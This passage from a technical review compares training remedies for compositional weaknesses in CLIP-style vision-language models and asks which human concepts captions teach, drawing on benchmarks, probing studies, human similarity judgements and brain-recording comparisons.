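Kamath and colleagues argue that every altered caption in this kind of training is wrong, so a model can succeed by detecting the alteration. The training includes no altered captions that keep the original meaning.

The models' average similarity scores on replaced words support this. CLIP gave 0.234 to the original caption, 0.226 to the wrong one and 0.229 to the correct rewording. DAC-LLM gave them 0.160, 0.134 and 0.131, scoring the correct rewording lowest. Some rewordings use unusual phrases, such as "ebony socks", which could lower any model's scores, but this doesn't explain why the problem grew after fine-tuning.

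DAC-LLM's lower scores for original captions are a problem in themselves, because developers often use CLIP's similarity scores to filter web data. If they switched to DAC-LLM but kept a threshold chosen for CLIP, they would reject many good image-caption pairs.

#### Adding rewordings to the training

The proposed fix trains the model on both kinds of change. The researchers had the language model LLaMA 2 reword COCO's 591,753 training captions without changing their meaning, and used rules to make a wrong version of each. Training added two losses to the ordinary contrastive loss. One separates each image from its wrong caption, and the other rewards keeping the correct rewording. Fine-tuning took about three hours on four graphics processors, but generating the rewordings took 36 hours.

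Compared with hard negatives alone, the combination reduced brittleness on replaced words from 21.0% to 16.9% and raised accuracy on both true captions from 55.7% to 58.0%. On changed order, accuracy improved by less than a point, and brittleness remained slightly higher than for the original CLIP.

The benefit came almost entirely from properties. Accuracy on both true captions rose from 60.8% to 67.7% when the replaced word was a property, but fell slightly, from 52.6% to 51.9%, when it was a relation. LLaMA 2 mostly replaced nouns and rarely changed relations, but generating more rewordings of relations didn't help much.

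Looser paraphrases are a poor substitute. The researchers compared a model called SVLC, trained on wrong captions with replaced words, with a version that also learned from paraphrases. They write that the paraphrases increased oversensitivity, but brittleness on replaced words fell from 39.9% to 29.8%. The paraphrases mainly hurt performance on changed word order, where accuracy on both true captions fell from 61.6% to 45.4%.

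### Training on short phrases without wrong captions

If wrong captions teach a model to recognise how they were made, it may be better to get harder comparisons from correct text. Pham and colleagues did this by training on short phrases such as "a red couch", which are harder than long captions to match without binding attributes to objects. Their method, C²LIP, fine-tunes SigLIP with two additional losses.

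For the first, standard language software finds the noun phrases in each caption. The text encoder reads the whole caption, and the method combines the vectors for each phrase's words into a phrase embedding, *c*. Training raises the similarity between an image and its own phrases and lowers its similarity to other images' phrases.

The second loss changes how training combines, or pools, the image patches. SigLIP normally produces one vector for the whole image. C²LIP also makes a separate image vector for each phrase:

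$$
\hat{v}(c)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}a_m(c)\,v_m
$$

Here *v*ₘ is the vector for patch *m*, and the weights *a*ₘ(*c*) add up to 1 and are larger for patches that match the phrase. For "a red couch", most of the weight should be on the couch patches. Training then matches the resulting vector to the phrase, which makes the vectors for those patches more likely to encode that the couch is red.

This extra pooling adds no parameters, and the model uses it only during training. Afterwards, the model runs exactly like the original SigLIP, with one vector per image and one per caption.

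The table compares C²LIP with SigLIP and with a version of SigLIP fine-tuned on the same captions in the ordinary way. SugarCrepe++ works on the same principle as the hard-positive test. Each image has two true captions, and the model must score both above the wrong one. The COCO column shows recall@5 for retrieval. All figures are percentages.

| Model | SugarCrepe, swaps | SugarCrepe++, replacements | SugarCrepe++, swaps | COCO | ImageNet |
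|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.7 | 69.5 | 45.7 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| NegCLIP | 75.3 | 69.1 | 53.4 | 73.9 | 55.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6 | 53.7 | 32.2 | 59.0 | 51.1 |
| SigLIP | 65.8 | 73.8 | 48.0 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| SigLIP, same captions | 69.7 | 73.5 | 49.8 | 80.3 | 75.9 |
| C²LIP | 73.1 | 79.7 | 55.2 | 82.7 | 73.5 |

DAC-LLM beats CLIP by 12 points on SugarCrepe's swaps but scores well below CLIP on both parts of SugarCrepe++, which confirms the oversensitivity on a second test. C²LIP improves scores on both benchmarks. Its absolute scores aren't comparable with NegCLIP's, because it starts from SigLIP, a stronger model than CLIP. It beats SigLIP fine-tuned on the same captions by 6.2 points on SugarCrepe++ replacements and 5.4 on swaps.

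Most of the improvement came from the phrase loss, which raised the SugarCrepe average from 81.7% to 85.3%. Adding the new pooling raised it only to 85.6%. The largest gain was on captions with an added attribute, from 87.0% to 94.9%. A text-only model can solve nearly all of those examples, so the gains on SugarCrepe++ are better evidence.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2.6 points. Pham and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower training data and partly to a representation that covers the whole scene rather than its main object. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so nearly all of the drop must come from the new objective.

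The benefit largely disappeared when the researchers attached a language model. A LLaVA model scored 83.9% on SugarCrepe with C²LIP's image encoder and 83.5% with SigLIP's. On SugarCrepe++, the scores were 69.7% and 68.1%. A language model that receives the separate patches may already be able to recover much of what C²LIP adds.

#### Predicting hidden words

Li and colleagues offer MACCO, another method that doesn't use wrong captions. It hides the words for properties and relations in a caption and trains the model to fill them in from the image. It also hides the matching parts of the image and reconstructs them from the caption. Training takes five passes over about 110,000 COCO image-caption pairs on one graphics processor.

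MACCO raised CLIP's score on ARO's relations from 58.7% to 73.1%, compared with 64.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. But CLIP's average accuracy on What'sUp and two related tests of position rose only from 41.8% to 43.2%, where guessing would give 41.7%. If a caption mentions a horse and grass, a model can often guess the hidden word "eating" from the other words. It would need the image to guess "left", but few COCO captions give it practice at that.

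### Comparing the remedies

The remedies teach different skills, so a developer should first decide which failure matters. The table lists the best-supported gain for each.

| Change | What improves | Main cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that name the missing details | Captions mention absence and time far more often; small gain in counting from a similar mix of data | Human labour for every image | Asking for several details at once may crowd out position |
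| Machine recaptioning | Small gain on SugarCrepe | Running a captioning model on every image | Repeats human omissions and adds false details |
| BiAug | Properties; slightly better retrieval | A language model, a detector and an image generator | Errors in the edited images |
| NegCLIP | Word order and some binding | Cheap rules and fine-tuning | Rejects some correct rewordings; loses 7.6 points on ImageNet |
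| Hard negatives and hard positives | Properties, with less brittleness | Generating a rewording for every caption | Little help with relations |
| C²LIP | Binding of properties to objects | Five passes over about three million pairs | Loses 2.6 points on ImageNet |

C²LIP has the best balance of gains and losses in these results for a model that has to match properties to objects. It was tested on only one size of SigLIP, so anyone using a different model should repeat the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning.

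None of these training methods has taught a contrastive model to tell left from right. NegCLIP stayed at 50% on ARO, MACCO's score barely changed on What'sUp, and C²LIP's phrases leave out the relations between objects. The loss that taught CLIP to count suggests that a successful method would need captions checked against the image, and wrong captions that differ from them only in the detail to be learned. To teach position, the captions would also have to use a single frame of reference.

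## Judging which human concepts captions transmit

Researchers find out what captions teach by comparing a caption-trained encoder with one trained on images alone. The image-only encoder learns by self-supervision, in which the training task comes from the images themselves. SimCLR, for instance, makes two versions of each photograph by cropping, flipping and recolouring it, then learns to match them among versions of other photographs. DINO, a more recent family, learns to give similar outputs for different crops of an image. If both encoders learn from the same images, anything that only the caption-trained one recognises probably came from the captions.

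### When a caption is worth more than extra images

SimCLR and CLIP use nearly the same contrastive loss, but SimCLR pairs an image with an altered copy of itself, while CLIP pairs it with a caption. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) used this similarity to compare the two methods in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* They gave both the same image network, training images and image alterations, then measured average linear-probe accuracy on 12 other recognition tasks.

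With about 120,000 COCO images, CLIP averaged 57.5% and SimCLR 56.0%. CLIP reached 61.3% when training picked anew from each image's five captions every time it used the image. With 100,000 images from a Flickr collection, whose captions are the titles people gave their photographs, CLIP fell to 34.7% while SimCLR stayed at 55.5%. The drop came from the titles rather than the pictures, because CLIP recovered to 54.8% when the captioning model BLIP rewrote the titles. CLIP also improved with more data, beating SimCLR by 58.8% to 55.4% on 500,000 Flickr images with their original titles. The team estimated that one COCO caption was worth two captions from CC3M or five Flickr titles.

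They also tested directly how much leaving objects out of captions matters. They wrote artificial captions from COCO's object labels, and CLIP scored 59.2% when every caption named every object and 57.7% when captions named a random selection. Omitting objects lowered the score by only 1.5 points, but all 12 tasks involved recognising things such as cars, flowers and scenes, not counting or locating them.

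In experiments with up to two million images, Santurkar and colleagues found that SimCLR improved little with more images, and concluded that a caption can be worth more than any number of images. That conclusion doesn't hold for newer image-only methods trained on far more images.

### The same images with and without captions

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO models on the same two billion web images. They attached each frozen encoder to the same language model and tested the combination on questions from 16 benchmarks. CLIP's scores mostly stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters. The DINO models kept improving up to 7 billion, the largest size tested, and overtook CLIP's average at 5 billion.

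*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that used 10 million images. The table gives accuracy (%) from both studies. The rows with two billion images are from Fan and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Training images | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories, linear probe | 10 million | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Car models, linear probe | 10 million | 74.7 | 54.1 |
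| Bird species, linear probe | 10 million | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flower species, linear probe | 10 million | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Questions about text in images | 10 million | 47.5 | 40.0 |
| Questions about text and charts | 2 billion | 36.1 | 26.8 |
| Questions that depend on visual detail | 2 billion | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| General questions | 2 billion | 72.2 | 72.8 |

Captions made no difference to broad categories but helped a lot with car models, probably because people selling or showing off a car write its make and model, so training rewards telling similar-looking cars apart. Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps with fine distinctions in general, but their flower results don't fit this.

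Captions also helped models read text in images, but they weren't necessary. Fan and colleagues kept only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, and trained a DINO model on them repeatedly so that it processed as many images as before. It scored 40.4% on text and charts, up from 26.8% with the full set of images and higher than CLIP. The method still relied on language, because a vision-language model had selected the images.

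At this size, an encoder trained on the same images without captions was 1.4 points better at questions about visual detail. The gap should be much larger if captions made an encoder discard most of what they leave out, so most of a small CLIP model's trouble with these details must have another cause. The gap grew in larger models, so captions may limit what a large encoder learns.

Image-only training has a drawback too. The DINO models can't do zero-shot classification, because nothing connects their embeddings to words. In the question tests, the language model had to learn that connection from further training on images and text.

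#### Depth, geometry and movement

Image-only encoders have a clearer advantage in estimating depth. In tests by Fan and colleagues, a linear predictor of depth had an error of 0.376 with their largest DINO model, 0.415 with a large CLIP-type model and 0.539 with SigLIP 2, all at the same image resolution. These encoders differ in size and training data, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in the table above.

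Training without captions doesn't give a model a full understanding of space. *SpaRRTa*, a 2026 benchmark of spatial awareness, notes that image-only models such as DINO learn almost entirely from flat images and can also lag on depth and geometry across several views. Encoders trained on images with known depth and camera positions learn both more directly.

For movement, the training images matter as much as the captions. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) attached a language model either to SigLIP or to V-JEPA, which learns from video without text. After the same further training, the SigLIP version scored 19.7 points lower on direction of movement, 11.5 lower on fine-grained actions and 7.7 lower on counting. The two encoders differ in architecture and data, and a still photograph seldom shows which way something is moving, whatever its caption says.

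The opposite is true for properties that people tend to name. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) checked 15 properties and found that the embeddings of DINOv2, an image-only model, were usable for only three: whether something is alive, its real size, and whether a person could move through the scene. Embeddings of captions captured more of what people describe, including materials and what objects are for. They were weak on brightness and fine texture, which captions rarely mention.

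### Comparing models with people's judgements

Recognising categories is only part of having human concepts. People also roughly agree on which things are alike. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the others. The standard collection, THINGS, has 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people about images of 1,854 objects, according to *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024).

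A model makes the same choice by finding the two images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity, which leaves the third as the odd one out. Suppose the images show a lemon, a tennis ball and an orange. A model that gives colour the most weight pairs the lemon with the ball and rejects the orange, while most people would probably reject the ball. The score is the share of the model's choices that match people's. Guessing gives 33%, and no model can reach 100% because people sometimes disagree.

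*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared many models in this way. Larger ImageNet models classified images better but didn't consistently agree more with people. Models trained on image-text pairs, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled images, agreed substantially more. Captions are therefore one way to bring models closer to human judgements, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of more varied data.

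Models were good at picking the odd one out when the distinguishing concept was food or animals, but poor when it was sport or royalty, especially if they had trained only on ImageNet. A crown and a throne look quite different, so their link to royalty is easier to learn from text or from images that show both.

Applying a learned linear transformation to the embeddings made the models match people's similarity judgements much better, including for new images and on two other sets of judgements. The models had therefore often encoded the relevant properties but weighted them differently from people, so a low score on this task doesn't show that a concept is missing.

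A high score on one measure of agreement with people also may not carry over to others. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared several such measures. Models' scores on its own learning tasks correlated at 0.54 to 0.61 with their odd-one-out scores, although both used the same images, and at −0.48 with a measure of whether models rely on the same parts of an image as people. A model can thus agree with people about which objects are alike while using different parts of the image to recognise them.

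### Whether captions make a model more like the brain

Neuroscientists use a similar comparison to ask whether language shapes human vision. They record brain activity while people look at photographs, then try to predict it from a model's features. *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024) found that CLIP and SigLIP predicted brain responses better than DINO. CLIP and SigLIP were also trained on far more images, so their captions may not explain the difference.

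*Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2023) compared models with the same architecture and training data. It found no evidence that captions helped the models predict brain activity, but captions did help them predict how people said the images made them feel. This makes sense, because people often express a reaction when they caption a photograph.

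Recordings from monkeys give another reason to doubt that a good fit comes from language. In *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025), Conwell, McMahon and colleagues used brain recordings from four people and six macaques who saw the same 1,000 photographs. They also tested language models given only the photographs' captions. The table shows how well each kind of model predicted activity in early visual areas, which respond to features such as edges, and in later areas, which respond to objects and scenes. Higher scores are better.

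| Visual areas | Image-only models | Caption-trained vision models | Language models given captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, later | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque, later | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human, early | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, early | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Captions predicted activity in the later visual areas of macaques about as well as in those of humans, even though macaques have no language. The researchers conclude that captions reflect the structure of the visible world, which both species learn by looking. Captions did much worse at predicting activity in early visual areas, but vision models trained on captions did as well there as models trained only on images. Caption-trained models evidently keep a good deal of low-level detail that is missing from their captions.

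Other results favour language more. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* describes networks that learned to turn an image into a language model's embedding of its caption. They matched brain activity better than many leading models, despite training on far less data. *Language modulates vision* (2025) reports that, in 33 stroke patients, the match between models and the left visual cortex depended on an intact connection to a language-related area. This is evidence that language affects vision in people, which the macaque results don't rule out.

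The dispute is hard to settle because these scores reflect only a small part of what a model encodes. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that the features most similar to brain activity were those that very different networks share. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. A model could therefore gain or lose the ability to tell left from right with almost no change in its score. *Representation Biases* adds that networks encode some features more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to the features' importance, which can also distort the comparison.

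### Looking for concepts inside the model

A more direct method is to look for a part of the network that corresponds to a concept. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a unit in CLIP that is active for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". The pixels of a photograph and a drawing of a character have little in common, and those of the written word have nothing in common with either. CLIP probably learns to connect them from captions, which can use the same name for all three.

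Writing in an image can also override what the image shows. Goh and colleagues stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that when an image contained writing, features related to text were far more dominant in CLIP than in DINO. It used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into many features, only a few of them active for any one image. A tester who wants to know whether CLIP recognises a person or an idea should therefore use images without writing.

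Finding a feature also doesn't show that the model connects it to a word. Researchers commonly name a feature by having a person describe what the images that activate it most have in common, or by having a program pick the word whose text embedding is closest to the feature's direction. The program always returns a word, even if the best match is poor. If a feature is active for objects on the left side of the image, a person might notice this, while the program might return "sofa". A name found by inspection shows that the encoder records something people recognise. Researchers can show that captions have connected the feature to language only if the word picks out the right images in a matching test. Any estimate of how many of CLIP's features have names depends on the naming method, the word list and how close a match the researchers accepted.

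### Why captions teach the colour of bananas

Colour seems to contradict the idea that models don't learn what people leave unsaid. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" appears 332% more often than "yellow banana" in a large collection of books. To compare text with people's knowledge, they asked online workers how often each of 521 objects has each of 11 colours.

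The study sorted the objects into those with one typical colour, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that can be almost any colour, such as cars. In the book collection, a colour word came directly before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions for the first group, 9.7% for the second and 20.3% for the third, which suggests that writers name a colour more often when readers are less able to guess it.

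Text-only language models reproduced this bias. When they filled in sentences such as "Most bananas are ...", their colour rankings correlated on average at about 0.42 with people's ratings and 0.63 with the word counts. The models, such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa, were small by current standards, so this doesn't show that today's language models get colours wrong.

To include CLIP in the comparison, Paik and colleagues trained a small network to predict an object's colours from its text embedding. CLIP received only phrases such as "A photo of an apple." When they trained the network on 311 objects, its predictions for other objects correlated with people's ratings at 0.64 using CLIP, compared with 0.55 using the best text-only model. With 13 training objects, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.43. Learning from images had reduced the bias but not removed it.

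CLIP's text encoder never receives an image, so it must have learned the colours through the contrastive loss. Suppose the caption "a banana" has the embedding *y* and appears with *n* images whose embeddings are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Its average similarity to them is

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y\cdot x_i = y\cdot\bar{x}
$$

where *x̄* is the average of the image embeddings. If we ignore the wrong pairs in the batch, this is largest when *y* points in the same direction as *x̄*. The caption's embedding therefore takes on whatever its images have in common, even if the caption doesn't mention it. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so "a banana" moves towards yellow.

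Leaving out the typical colour can even help a model learn it. Suppose that 80 of 100 banana photographs show yellow bananas and 20 show green ones. If captions mention the colour for 5% of the yellow bananas and 50% of the green ones, four say "yellow banana" and ten say "green banana". Anyone who counted only the colour words would conclude that most bananas are green. But of the 86 captions that say only "banana", 76 (88%) accompany a yellow one. That is higher than the 80% among all the photographs because people label the colour of green bananas more often.

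The same calculation explains why captions don't transmit position. In photographs captioned "a mug and a plate", the mug is on the left about half the time and on the right the other half. Any part of the image embedding that represents the arrangement averages out to nearly zero, so the caption's embedding contains nothing about it. The text encoder can learn a detail that captions omit only if that detail is nearly always the same for the thing named.

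Colour is also easier to learn from captions than position, because people tend to mention colour when it varies. Captions such as "red car" and "blue car" train the image encoder to separate colours, and this separation then applies to bananas too.

In this way, captions teach a model what colour to expect a banana to be, not how to see the colour of a particular banana. Models can likewise learn to associate dogs with four legs, and generative models often answer "four" when shown a dog with five. A test of colour recognition should include images of green and blue bananas.

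### Sorting concepts by test

We can sort concepts by which tests a model passes:

- A concept is **anchored** if its name reliably picks out the right images from close alternatives.
- It is **encoded but unanchored** if the name fails but another way of reading the image encoder's output, such as a linear probe, succeeds on new images.
- It is **not found by probing** if both fail, even though the same kind of probe, with as many training examples, succeeds on a comparable concept.

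The table applies this to CLIP and gives the most relevant results for each concept.

| Concept | Matching with words | Another way of reading the encoder | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of object | 76% on ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 85% with a linear probe | Anchored |
| Colour of a single object | 90–97% when captions name a different coloured shape | Probes recover colour even with two objects | Anchored |
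| Which object has which colour | 58%, chance 50% | 96% with a probe, compared with 66% for encoders trained to ignore binding | Encoded but unanchored |
| Number, two to ten | 32%, chance 11% | 95% for counting legs, with probes on several vision encoders | Partly anchored |
| Left and right | 2% of pairs, chance 25% | 93% of pairs when LLaVA-1.5 reads the image patches | Encoded but unanchored |
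| Absence of a named object | 11% for "no X", chance 50% | 89% when a program reverses the score for "X" | Encoded but unanchored |

A model can learn to match a word to images without learning to match the word's definition to them. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) found that CLIP's scores depend heavily on the category name and much less on a description of the object's details. A tester who uses "a bird with a yellow breast and a long forked tail" may therefore find that CLIP fails on a species it recognises by name. Even the names of rare species are only weakly linked to images, since accuracy falls as the number of matching captions falls.

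The entry for colour applies only to objects that stand alone or differ clearly from the others. The 90–97% score comes from captions that could differ in colour or shape, so it doesn't test colour alone. The evidence for binding comes from computer-generated scenes, and no comparable evidence shows that CLIP can match shirts to their wearers in a photograph of a crowd.

Captions transmit number only partly, since CLIP beats guessing on CountBench but is still usually wrong. The probes counted legs on known kinds of animal, so they don't show that an encoder can count cups on a crowded table. Testers should report results for small and large numbers separately, because a model may learn "two" from captions without learning "seven".

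The result for position depends on which output the tester probes, because LLaVA-1.5 got its left-right information from the patch vectors. A probe on the pooled embedding might therefore put position in a different group than a probe on the patch vectors would. Both results would be useful, but a search engine that stores one vector per image can use only the result from the pooled embedding.

Absence needs the most care, because the 89% score relies on CLIP detecting an object the user has named. Detecting without a prompt that a kitchen has no sink is harder, because it requires predicting that a kitchen would have a sink and then detecting that this one doesn't. The 89% score doesn't measure this, and neither do multiple-choice questions that list the missing objects.

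#### What belongs in the last group

None of the six concepts clearly belongs in the group that probing fails to find. One candidate is binding for pairings absent from the training data, where even the learned matrix failed. But that matrix learned from matching captions, so a separate probe for colour might still succeed.

Direction of movement is a better candidate for a concept that encoders trained on still images fail to learn. In *V-JEPA-LM*, SigLIP scored 39.9% on direction after ordinary training on video captions and questions. Adding examples that contrasted different versions of an event raised its accuracy on speed from 34.0% to 45.4%, but its accuracy on direction rose only to 40.0%. V-JEPA scored 63.3% on direction with the same additional examples. SigLIP processes each frame separately, so its low score on direction could still come from how the language model compared the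 frames.

A probe may have failed only because it was too simple or had too few examples. Before putting a concept in this group, a tester should train the probe on more images, try the patch vectors as well as the pooled embedding, and run the same test on an encoder trained only on images. If the probe succeeds on the image-only encoder but still fails on the caption-trained one, and both encoders learned from the same images, the captions are a plausible cause. If it fails on both, the images may not have shown the concept clearly enough for either encoder to learn it.
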